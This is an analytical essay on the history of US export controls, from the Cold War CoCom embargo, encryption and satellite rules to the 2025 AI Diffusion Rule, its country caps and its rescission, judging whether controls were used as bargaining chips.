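American officials had traded away export controls before the ZTE case. The United States has restricted peacetime exports of advanced technology since the late 1940s, and presidents of both parties have loosened or tightened those restrictions to influence other governments. Three older controls have left enough of a record to examine: the Cold War embargo on communist countries, the 1990s limits on encryption software, and the 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same rules as missiles.

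### How CoCom worked

In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members: the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia. It was not based on a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that it remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against communist countries. Delegates negotiated common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use products, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

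CoCom decided by consensus. A company that wanted to sell a listed computer to Moscow applied to its own government, which then asked the other members for an exception and had to show that the item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to reach a military user. Any member could block the sale, so the United States and its competitors in CoCom could veto each other's exports.

CoCom's members did not all have the same purpose. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder 1991), a history published by the National Academies, lists three aims for the 1949 act: to relieve shortages of critical materials, to support foreign policy and to protect national security. American presidents therefore had a legal basis for using controls as a diplomatic tool from the beginning. Most of the allies, some of them reluctantly, had agreed only to deny the Soviet Union technology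 of military value. This makes it harder to set a baseline for judging mission creep, because a president who loosened controls to reward Soviet behaviour was acting within US law but outside his understanding with the allies.

In 1962 Congress also extended the controls to goods that could add to a hostile country's economic potential, not just its military potential. In 1976 a Defense Department task force argued that officials should worry less about finished products and more about the knowledge needed to make them. That was a sensible view of where military advantage comes from, but civilian factories usually rely on the same knowledge. The task force even thought ordinary commercial computers worth controlling, because widespread use of them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. BIS made a similar argument in 2022, when it restricted chip sales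 to every Chinese buyer because military and civilian users were hard to tell apart. In both cases the controls became less closely targeted at military uses, while their stated purpose remained security.

### Trade as reward and punishment

Exceptions rose to thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. One allowed an American company, Bryant Grinder, to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve the guidance of its missiles.

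Congress rewrote the export statute in 1969 to favour more trade with the Soviet bloc. But according to Wallerstein and Snyder, the Nixon administration linked partial relaxation of the controls to improvements in Soviet behaviour, using trade in non-strategic goods as leverage. Officials under President Carter called their version "conditioned flexibility". When they wanted to show displeasure with Moscow, they restricted oil and gas exploration equipment and common computer products, which CoCom allowed its members to sell. At other times the State Department wanted to ease controls to encourage agreement on arms control. George Shultz, a former Treasury secretary then in business, complained that companies could not plan around this "light switch" diplomacy.

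These episodes fail the exchange test, because releasing a dissident in return for oil drills would not have made the drills any less useful to the Soviet armed forces. But the drills had little military use, so the US government gave up little security by bargaining with them. Presidents also acted openly, under a law that permitted controls for foreign policy reasons. Most of these cases were therefore open issue linkage rather than mission creep, at least by the standards of American law.

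After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter restricted grain sales and stopped licensing technology exports to the Soviet Union, and the CoCom members agreed to request no more exceptions for it. The technology ban does well on constancy, because the Soviet Union had become more dangerous. It also had some connection to the war, because Soviet units had entered Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western companies had equipped. The grain embargo had no such connection, and President Reagan ended it in 1981 under political pressure at home, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, so it fails on both fit and constancy.

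### The Siberian gas pipeline

Western European companies were helping the Soviet Union build a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Europe. American officials disliked the project because it would make their allies dependent on Soviet energy. When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American parts or technology.

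European governments were furious and told their companies to honour their Soviet contracts. Britain and France used blocking statutes, laws that forbid companies on their territory to obey another country's rules. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, usually Reagan's closest ally, complained that the policy was costing British jobs. The British also pointed out that American farmers were still selling wheat to Moscow. The Reagan administration answered that buying wheat used up the Soviet Union's foreign currency, whereas selling gas would earn it more. The distinction had some economic logic, but it also placed the cost of the policy on European manufacturers and spared American farmers.

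Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, although Poland was still under martial law. He said the allies had agreed to a common approach to East-West trade, including tighter strategic controls, but the French government denied being party to an agreement. The concession he claimed would have served general security but done nothing for Poland, the declared reason for the sanctions. The timing also fails the constancy test, because the allies' resistance had changed but the situation in Poland had not.

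The Soviet Union was barely affected, but relations within CoCom suffered. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the other leading members distrusted American motives for years afterwards and often failed, or refused, to separate American foreign policy from shared security aims. None of them later agreed to require permission for re-exports or to carry out intrusive checks on how buyers used dual-use goods. The underlying disagreement was older. In *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, Mastanduno (1990) counts East-West trade among the most divisive issues in the Atlantic alliance and finds that American officials generally favoured broader restrictions than their allies did.

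### From strictest treatment to preferred customer

After the Korean War began, CoCom controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union, a difference its members called the "China differential". Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, uses American, British, Japanese and Chinese archives to trace its decline. The members dropped the differential in 1957. In 1969 they introduced a new one covering 42 items to slow China's nuclear weapons programme. By March 1975 only computers were left on that list.

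That May, the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer company, applied through its parent to sell China a Cyber 172, a powerful machine for analysing seismic data from offshore oil exploration. American officials worried that China might divert it to military work, and in March 1976 they proposed strict limits on its use for at least three years. The company offered instead to keep a technician on site for 18 months, with possible later visits. The Chinese buyer accepted but did not give the technician unrestricted access. The United States approved the sale on 20 October 1976 and withdrew its objection in CoCom. Mao Zedong had died the month before, and senior American officials described the approval as "a gesture of support to the new Chinese leadership".

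The exchange test gives a result similar to the one for ZTE. The written terms reduced the risk, because a technician beside the machine made diversion harder. The wish to support Mao's successors had no bearing on what the computer could do. Nobody can now say whether the safeguards would have been enough without that political motive, but negotiations over them had gone on for months before Mao died.

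Diplomacy played a larger part after 1978. In January 1979 President Carter assured Deng Xiaoping that advanced computers certified for civilian use would cause no problem, and suggested long leases to get around the strict controls on sales. In August Vice President Mondale told Chinese leaders that the United States would ease controls on several advanced technologies. In October the Defense Department revised its guidelines so that reviewers would consider how each export to China affected the military balance. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States asked CoCom to treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union, and the other members broadly agreed. At the April 1980 meeting, the French delegate took the opportunity to ask for American approval of three sales to China that Washington was holding up.

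There is a serious security argument for this "China tilt". China and the Soviet Union had become enemies, so a stronger China could tie down Soviet forces, and a control that loosens when the danger falls can still pass the constancy test. But in May 1982 Japan and the United States agreed to approve sales of two computers that Gong describes as sophisticated enough to help design Chinese nuclear weapons. The tilt also began before the invasion of Afghanistan and came with a trade agreement and diplomatic recognition. American officials may well have thought that China posed less danger, but they were also using access to technology to build a relationship. The Japanese government complained at the time that Washington and London were putting diplomatic goals ahead of CoCom's procedures.

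In the 1980s, exports to China received easier treatment if their technology fell below a level known as the "Green Line". The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Export Policy and National Security* estimates that export controls covered about $80 billion of American foreign sales in 1985. Some $56 billion of that involved technology below the old Green Line, which the United States had been selling to China without controls. A policy meant to keep technology from communist countries was thus creating paperwork for allies who wanted goods that a communist country could buy freely.

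China's preferential treatment outlasted the Soviet Union. A British government briefing, FCO (1992), noted that the Green Line still gave China better treatment in several areas. The Americans were then proposing to remove that advantage by treating the former Soviet republics better.

### Commercial motives and the Toshiba affair

Some allies suspected that Washington used CoCom to protect American sales, and commercial interests did play a part. In 1969 the State Department argued that easing American restrictions on China would let American companies compete with European and Japanese ones. In 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve the sale of an IBM computer to a Chinese factory. Japan objected that the computer's main parts came from outside the United States and that Tokyo should make the request. The United States withdrew its request, IBM's Japanese subsidiary applied through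 the Japanese government, and CoCom approved the sale. *Economic Containment* (Mastanduno 1993) discusses both this export competition and American "tactical linkage" in explaining the decline of CoCom's strategic embargo.

The evidence that the United States kept controls to favour its own companies is weaker. American rules were stricter than CoCom's from the start, because Washington also controlled many products on its own. A National Academies panel estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, much of it in lost sales. Largely anecdotal evidence suggested that foreign customers had begun to avoid American components. A government trying to protect its exporters would have chosen a less expensive method. Commercial pressure on CoCom mostly loosened controls, and each member's exceptions encouraged the others to ask for more.

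The sale that did CoCom the most public damage took place in the 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied a Soviet shipyard with computer-controlled milling machines that could cut quieter propellers, which make submarines harder for NATO to track. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba had turned Soviet buyers away until it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government's excuses were that the machines were only slightly above the limit, that détente had been in fashion and that CoCom did not work very well.

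The affair became public in 1987, two months after the National Academies panel had called for reform. Members of Congress, angry in part over Japanese trade competition, smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Reagan administration stopped seriously considering looser controls. The control nevertheless passes all three tests. It covered a machine with a specific military use, Washington had not offered to lift it in exchange for anything, and the danger had not gone away. Historians can still argue about how much difference the machines made, since Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. The more general lesson is that once members saw one another selling restricted goods under exceptions, a company could tell itself that obeying the rules only handed business to its rivals.

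### Encryption and the offer of 1996

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American officials worried that if foreigners used it, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, might no longer understand what it collected, so the government licensed most encryption exports as munitions. In the early 1990s American companies could export mass-market products with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but needed individual licences for most stronger products. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as long for a 56-bit key as for a 40-bit one.

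In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an NSA-designed device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Americans were free to choose other products, but officials offered easier export for devices that used the chip. The chip sold badly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the feature that gave investigators access and still encrypt their calls.

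Vice President Gore then announced a more direct offer from the administration in October 1996. From January 1997, companies could export 56-bit products for up to two years, in renewable six-month periods, if they committed to developing products with key recovery. Under key recovery, the user or a third party keeps a spare key, or the means of rebuilding one, which the government can obtain with legal authority. The president also moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules.

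In this case the government bargained over an export control with an American industry instead of a foreign state. At first sight the bargain passes the exchange test, because the government feared foreign messages it could not read, and recoverable keys would make them readable. But the FBI also wanted key recovery for investigations inside the United States, where no law restricted encryption. Companies preferred to sell one version of a product worldwide, so a condition on exports would help determine what Americans could buy.

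Officials argued publicly for police access, which counts against calling this mission creep. But they had no good reason to pursue it through export controls. Congress had passed no law requiring key recovery, and the administration kept assuring Americans that they could use whatever encryption they liked. A control that officials had justified by foreign intelligence needs was now also serving domestic policing. On balance, the offer fits the definition of mission creep better than most of what Washington did in CoCom, where the foreign policy purpose was at least in the statute.

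The encryption controls were also poorly matched to their security purpose. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but required a licence for a floppy disk containing the same programs. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption. The controls probably did keep it out of many ordinary products abroad for several years, since most people use whatever comes with their software. But determined adversaries, who mattered most to the NSA, had the least difficulty getting it elsewhere.

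Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, an unlawful demand for permission before publishing. An appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent.

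By then the administration was already easing the controls. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. That September the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. It announced much looser rules in September 1999, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to private buyers in most of the world after a technical review. It kept the ban on exports to countries it listed as state sponsors of terrorism.

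The record does not show that the risk fell. A foreign government's well-encrypted messages were as hard to read in 2000 as in 1996. The controls had become less useful, because better products were available abroad, and harder to defend. The *Bernstein* case was one reason, but more than 250 members of the House were also sponsoring a bill to loosen the rules, and software companies had been lobbying for years. The 1999 announcement came four months after the *Bernstein* ruling, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

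### Satellites and the munitions list

American companies began to launch commercial satellites on Chinese rockets around 1990 because the launches were cheap. In 1994, in return for China's promise not to sell certain missiles, the US government lifted sanctions that had held up satellite exports. The promise concerned proliferation, a real security matter, but it did not reduce the risk that China would learn something useful from handling American satellites.

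In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed just after take-off with a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, took part in a review of the failure, and members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice would also make Chinese missiles more reliable. Also in 1996, President Clinton decided to move the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which promotes exports as well as controlling them, and critics suspected that business was coming before security.

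The House select committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* explains that Congress could place satellites under either of two systems. Commerce controlled dual-use goods under one statute, and another statute covered munitions. In the defence bill of 1998, Congress put commercial communications satellites back on the munitions list from March 1999. The rules for that list, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), also apply to components. A European company that built an American part into its satellite therefore needed American permission to send the satellite to another country, even just for launch.

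The 1998 law passes the exchange test because it had a sincere security purpose and Congress did not offer to trade it for anything. It does badly on fit because it treated even a Canadian television company's satellite, launched from French Guiana, much like a missile. The danger was that American engineers might teach Chinese rocket designers. Congress could have dealt with that without such broad controls by requiring government monitors at technical meetings with China, and the law did also require monitoring.

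Foreign manufacturers began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. In 2005 a Chinese rocket launched one of them, Apstar 6, built by the French company Alcatel. China therefore kept launching Western satellites, and the United States had less control over the launches than before.

Lind and Mastanduno report that American companies' share of the world satellite market dropped from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, and attribute the fall to the controls. The figures come from a 2007 study by the US Air Force. A loss of 22 percentage points means that American companies lost about a third of their share, but there are several reasons not to blame the law for all of it:

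- It took effect in March 1999, and a large satellite usually takes two or three years to build. If the study counted deliveries, much of the early decline would reflect orders from before the law.
- The telecoms boom collapsed after 2000, and satellite orders with it. American and European manufacturers did not necessarily lose the same customers.
- European manufacturers had been merging and improving their products, and would probably have gained ground anyway.
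- The market is small. If operators order 20 large satellites in a year, 22 percentage points amount to between four and five of them, so a few decisions can move the share a long way.

A better test would separate customers by how much the law mattered to them. An operator with Chinese investors, or one that wanted a cheap Chinese launch, had a strong reason to avoid American parts, while an American operator launching from Florida had little. If American manufacturers lost ground mainly with the first kind of customer, the controls would be the likely cause. If they lost ground equally with both, competition would explain more of the loss. The total share figures are consistent with a substantial effect, which the appearance of ITAR-free products makes plausible, but they do not measure it.

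Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman who voted for the 1998 law, now cites it as a warning against new chip legislation. In Townhall, a conservative website, he wrote that Congress had acted with good intentions but had given foreign competitors a reason to build around American technology. His criticism is somewhat more credible because he supported the law, but he was also campaigning against bills that chip companies oppose, and he did not separate the law's effects from other causes of the decline. The comparison with chips is also imperfect, because satellite customers in 1999 could turn to established European manufacturers, while buyers of the best AI chips have had fewer alternatives.

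His point about how long the mistake lasted is stronger. The Defense and State Departments eventually concluded that the rules were hurting American industry and national security, but they could not move satellites off the list because Congress had put them there by statute. This was the opposite failure of constancy from the pipeline sanctions, since the policy stayed the same after the government's assessment had changed. It was not mission creep, because nobody had given the control a new purpose.

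### Were controls ever bargaining chips?

CSIS's claim that export controls "were never treated as bargaining chips" is historically wrong. Nixon used the relaxation of controls as leverage over the Soviet Union, officials described the 1976 computer sale as a diplomatic gesture, and the Clinton administration offered companies export relief in return for key recovery. Lind and Mastanduno criticise the 2025 bargaining over chips and minerals, but they also describe Cold War officials using controls as "carrots or sticks".

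It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Cold War presidents bargained mostly with goods of little military value, and mostly for political or security concessions. No president in these cases openly sold access to militarily important technology for money or a better trade deal. CSIS also accepts that officials were right to adjust controls when an adversary's behaviour changed. Read broadly, this exception would cover much of Nixon's linkage, since Nixon wanted to change Soviet behaviour. The exception makes sense only if the behaviour is related to the reason for the control. An arms control agreement might justify easing a control on missile technology, but better treatment of dissidents would not.

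### How the controls ended

| Control | In force | Duration | What came before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949 to March 1994 | about 45 years | Collapse of the Soviet bloc |
| Pipeline sanctions | December 1981 to November 1982 | 11 months | Defiance by European allies |
| Key recovery as a condition for exporting 56-bit encryption | January 1997 to December 1998 | 2 years | Industry opposition and a public demonstration that 56-bit keys were weak |
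| Satellites on the munitions list | March 1999 to November 2014 | more than 15 years | A new act of Congress |

Of the three cases, only CoCom ended because the threat that justified it disappeared, and its members still took more than two years after the Soviet Union broke up to close it. In 1996 they replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has a common list but lets each government decide on its own exports.

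The other three ended mainly because of the harm they caused, and how quickly they ended depended on who had the power to change them. Reagan could lift the pipeline sanctions himself when the allies refused to cooperate, and the Clinton administration could rewrite its own encryption rules. The satellite manufacturers had to wait for Congress, which returned the president's power to move most commercial satellites off the munitions list in January 2013. The new satellite rules took effect in November 2014.

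The same discretion that lets a president correct a bad control quickly also lets him offer to change it in a negotiation, since another government will not make concessions in return for a promise that only Congress can keep. In 1998 Congress took away the president's discretion over satellite exports because it distrusted how he was using it, and for more than a decade officials could not fix a rule they thought harmful. Congress restored the discretion in 2013, but the president still could not allow satellite exports to China under the looser rules.

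## The AI Diffusion Rule: country tiers, caps and rescission

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the chip controls to the whole world with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect that day, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It remains the most detailed American plan for deciding how much computing power other countries may have, and in it BIS set out what a foreign government could offer in return for more.

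### From small shipments to large clusters

The earlier controls restricted even small numbers of chips because BIS believed military and intelligence services in certain countries could use them. The Diffusion Rule addressed clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, wherever a company might build them. BIS called this "a logical extension" of its previous controls.

BIS weighed three conflicting considerations. Any export of advanced models, or of the chips used to make them, raises the risk of theft or diversion, even if the buyer is a trusted company in an allied country. But people elsewhere will not get the full benefits of AI, which BIS said included benefits for medicine, education and the United Nations' development goals, unless foreign organisations can buy chips. BIS also held that American security depends on the United States staying ahead in AI, and that American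 developers might need to build clusters abroad to do so.

The rule came closer to the safety rationale than any earlier chip control. BIS worried about terrorists obtaining a model and about AI helping non-experts make biological weapons. It also wanted the largest clusters and most advanced models to spread in stages, so that people could first study the risks of each generation and develop safeguards. These stages applied only abroad, and the rule did not require a company training a dangerous model in the United States to slow down.

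### Who was in each tier

The regulation does not number its groups of countries, but lawyers and journalists soon spoke of three tiers.

- **Top:** the United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence after certifying that they would follow certain conditions.
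- **Middle:** every country not in the other two, including Poland, Portugal, Israel, India, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
- **Bottom:** Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie lists them in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and they range from China, Russia and Iran to Haiti and Zimbabwe. BIS left its strict rules for them unchanged.

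BIS applied two criteria to the top tier: the government had taken measures against diversion, and the country had an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI for interests the country shared with the United States and its allies. A country can meet the first criterion by improving its customs service and export laws. The second has less to do with the risk of diversion and is harder for a small country to influence.

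The tiers divided existing alliances, with 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the European Union's 27 in the middle tier. Eligibility for the top-tier exception depended on a buyer's headquarters as well as its location, so a Polish company could not use the exception for its data centre in Germany.

### What a middle-tier buyer could get

A Polish company that wanted a modest number of chips did not need a licence. Each buyer, counted together with its parent company, could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit was about 1,700 H100s. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it was within the limit.

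A company that wanted 3,000 H100s had to apply for a licence and attach a purchase order. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips in the country totalled 790 million TPP, and would then deny further applications. That limit covered 2025 through 2027 and equalled 50,000 H100s, so this order would have used 6 percent of it. Licence-free purchases did not count towards the limit, and licensed chips that broke down or left the country would stop counting.

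A middle-tier government could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), by committing to protect the chips in line with American security interests. BIS created a list of countries that had given such assurances, which was empty when it published the rule.

### How the cap would have shrunk

BIS set the cap in TPP rather than in chips, so the number of chips it allowed depended on the model. Poland could have had about 37,800 of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 1,250 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second. Its TPP is 2 × 1,250 × 16, or 40,000, so the cap would have allowed 19,750 of them. If a future chip were ten times as powerful as the H100, the cap would have allowed 5,000.

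Poland's cap of 19,750 B200s would have matched 50,000 H100s in total performance, and the chips would probably have used less electricity. The cap shrank more seriously relative to the clusters that developers were expected to build. BIS estimated how quickly those clusters would grow when it set separate limits on the computing power that each approved data centre company, or National Validated End User, could hold in a given middle-tier country. It set these limits about 12 months behind what it thought the most advanced models would need.

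| Period | Limit for one approved company in one country | In H100s | Cap for the whole country as a share of that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 | 125% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million TPP | 100,000 | 50% |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million TPP | 270,000 | 18% |
| 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 | 16% |

The companies' limits rose eightfold while the country cap stayed the same. By 2027, all the Polish buyers that relied on ordinary licences would together have shared less than a sixth of the computing power BIS thought was needed to keep one cluster a year behind the leaders. An approved company's chips did not count towards the cap, and a country could have several such companies. BIS said it intended the caps to encourage buyers to apply for approval.

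### Conditions for trusted operators

Large data centre companies from the top tier could apply for a broader status, Universal Validated End User, which covered every country outside the bottom tier. In return they had to limit where they put their chips:

- no more than 25 percent of their computing power could be outside the top tier, so at least 75 percent had to be inside it;
- no more than 7 percent could be in any one middle-tier country;
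- American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 of those in Poland. That is more than Poland's entire cap, but the chips would not have counted towards it, because BIS counted only chips exported under licences. For many middle-tier countries, the simplest way to get a lot of computing power would have been to invite an American cloud company to build there.

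The Bureau of Industry and Security attached long security guidelines to both kinds of approval. Operators had to have constant guard patrols or an intrusion detection system, keep server rooms windowless, run background checks on staff and count their chips twice a year. They had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from the bottom tier. Even non-American operators had to follow American rules on outbound investment, which would have restricted their investments in Chinese technology. An approved company could not train the most advanced models in middle-tier countries without permission, but it could let customers there use such models over a network.

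The rule also restricted the export of model weights for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights or an equally capable model's weights were already public. By default, BIS denied licenses for companies based outside the top tier. Companies based in the top tier could store the weights in middle-tier countries if they met the security requirements.

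### Control, promotion and leverage in one rule

Most provisions served more than one purpose, but they can be sorted by the main one.

| Provision | Main purpose | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Denial for the bottom tier; controls on model weights | Control | They keep the strongest AI from rivals and thieves |
| Licence-free sales to the top tier; the allowance of 1,700 H100s | Promotion | Ordinary sales continue with little paperwork |
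| Country cap | Control, with leverage | It limits clusters and gives governments a reason to negotiate |
| Doubling of the cap | Leverage | More chips in return for security commitments |
| Removal of Chinese equipment by approved operators | Control, with promotion | It lowers the risk of theft and opens a market for other suppliers |
| 25 and 7 percent limits | Control | They keep large clusters out of countries that BIS considered riskier |
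| Half of American companies' computing power at home | Industrial policy | It steers construction to the United States, even away from close allies |

BIS classed Britain and Japan as low-risk, so limiting how many chips companies put there does little to prevent diversion. There is still a security argument for keeping half at home, because the US government can protect, inspect or regulate a data centre on its own territory more easily than one abroad. BIS did not make that argument for this limit, and it had just said that American developers might need clusters abroad to keep their lead.

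On paper the rule passes the exchange test. The concessions it listed were protection for the chips, security at the data centres and distance from Chinese suppliers and armed forces, all of which bear on the risk. Unlike later proposals, it required no payment, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* points out. A less scrupulous negotiator could still have exploited its wording. It allowed an increase of "up to" 100 percent without specifying what a country had to do to get 50 percent or the full amount, and officials could seek assurances to advance "foreign policy interests" as well as security. If either government ended the arrangement between them, approved companies in the foreign country could lose their status. Nobody used these powers, so it is unknown how officials would have used them.

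With the Diffusion Rule, BIS moved a long way from its 2022 aim of keeping chips from China's armed forces and security agencies. But it published its reasons, tied them to wording on technological leadership in the Export Control Reform Act, and invited comments until the compliance date, receiving 67 according to the Federal Register. This counts as a fresh justification under the definition used here, although BIS asked for comments only after issuing the rule. The rule was therefore mostly an open change of purpose rather than mission creep. The main exception is the limit on American companies' foreign data centres, for which BIS gave no separate reason.

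### Did the caps follow the risk?

BIS described two dangers that defenders of the caps can cite. The first was that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without chip controls to buy restricted chips. A worldwide licence requirement would at least let officials see where large shipments were going. The second was the theft of model weights. Companies usually store a model near the chips that train or run it, so keeping the largest clusters out of less secure places also keeps the best models out.

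The sizes of the allowance and the cap make some sense on this view. If an H100 sustains about a third of its peak speed during training, a year's licence-free allowance of 1,700 chips would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of all 50,000 chips in a country's cap would take about ten weeks. BIS presumably expected several buyers to share the cap, but a government that used all the chips for one national project could have trained a model above the threshold in a few months.

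The caps were less suited to stopping smuggling. The allowance applied to each buyer, and the rule did not limit the number of buyers, so ten shell companies with different owners could together have obtained 17,000 H100s a year without a licence. Each company would have had to sign a certificate for the exporter to send to BIS, but smugglers are used to signing false documents. The twice-yearly counts of chips at approved data centres would probably have been more useful against smuggling than a national cap.

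Poland protested its exclusion from the top tier, and the European Commission argued that buyers in the European Union were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland belongs to NATO and is among its biggest spenders on defence relative to GDP. It also shares a single market with Germany, which was in the top tier, and there are no customs checks at their border, so separate chip rules for the two countries would have been awkward to enforce. BIS set out its criteria for the top tier but did not publish assessments of individual countries, so Polish officials could not tell which criterion their country had failed.

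The uniform cap fits the security rationale even less well. Poland, with about 37 million people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, had the same limit, equivalent to one H100 for every 740 Poles and one for every 28,000 Indians. If the cap had followed the risk of diversion, countries with better controls would have started with higher limits. BIS could reply that governments could earn a higher limit by giving assurances, and that approved companies did not depend on the cap. That reply is partly persuasive, but it implies that the cap was a starting point for negotiation rather than a measure of risk.

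### Rescission by press release

On 13 May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

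None of these reasons was that the risk of diversion had fallen. On the same day, BIS issued guidance to help companies recognise diversion tactics and warned them about letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models. Under the constancy test, the policy changed while the risk did not. The best defence of the rescission is that a new administration weighed the same risk against the rule's drawbacks and reached a different conclusion. The timing suggests that the administration also wanted to clear the way for chip deals in the Gulf. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia that day on the trip that produced those deals, and the rule would have capped sales to both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But he had good reasons to drop the rule even without the deals, including allies' complaints and opposition from American chip companies.

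The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalising the rescission, and the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the announcement as an "intent to rescind". The regulation did not appear for another 18 months. On 26 August 2026 the copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes them, still contained the limit on American companies' foreign data centres. BIS removed the rule through its November 2026 regulation on remote access, in which it wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. The rule has had no legal force since 19 November 2026.

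During those 18 months, an exporter that shipped 5,000 H100s to Warsaw without a licence would have broken a regulation that BIS had not formally rescinded, relying on the agency's promise not to enforce it. BIS kept its promise, but companies had less certainty than the word "rescission" implied, because officials could have withdrawn the promise as easily as they had made it. BIS never applied the caps, so there is no record of how much smuggling they would have stopped or how many governments would have offered assurances in exchange for higher caps.

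### Replacement drafts in early 2026

BIS had also promised a replacement rule. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations, and details reached the press the following week. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, relaying a Bloomberg report, described a worldwide licensing system based on the size of each installation, without an exemption for close allies. Reuters saw a document with similar contents. Its account, in The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, and the one in Tom's Hardware together give these steps:

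- An installation of fewer than 1,000 chips might still need a licence. To be exempt, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to use software that prevented linking them into a larger cluster.
- Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have to provide assurances from their government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits by American export control officials.
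- Above that, the United States might ask for investment in American AI data centres.

Under the Diffusion Rule a French company could have bought any number of chips without a licence by signing a certificate, but under the 2026 draft it would have faced roughly the same requirements as a company in Malaysia. Middle-tier buyers might have been better off under the draft. Tom's Hardware reported the thresholds in terms of Nvidia's GB300, which is of the same generation as the B200 and has at least as high a TPP. At 40,000 TPP each, 200,000 chips come to 8 billion TPP, ten times the old country cap and more than BIS would have let one approved company install in a middle-tier country in 2027.

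If the press accounts are right, the investment condition fails the exchange test more clearly than anything else in these general rules. Building a data centre in Ohio before applying for a licence would not make a French company's chips in France any safer. If the investment were meant to give the company more to lose by breaking the rules, as supporters could argue, a deposit like the $400 million ZTE placed in escrow would be enough, and officials would set its size by the risk rather than by the number of chips.

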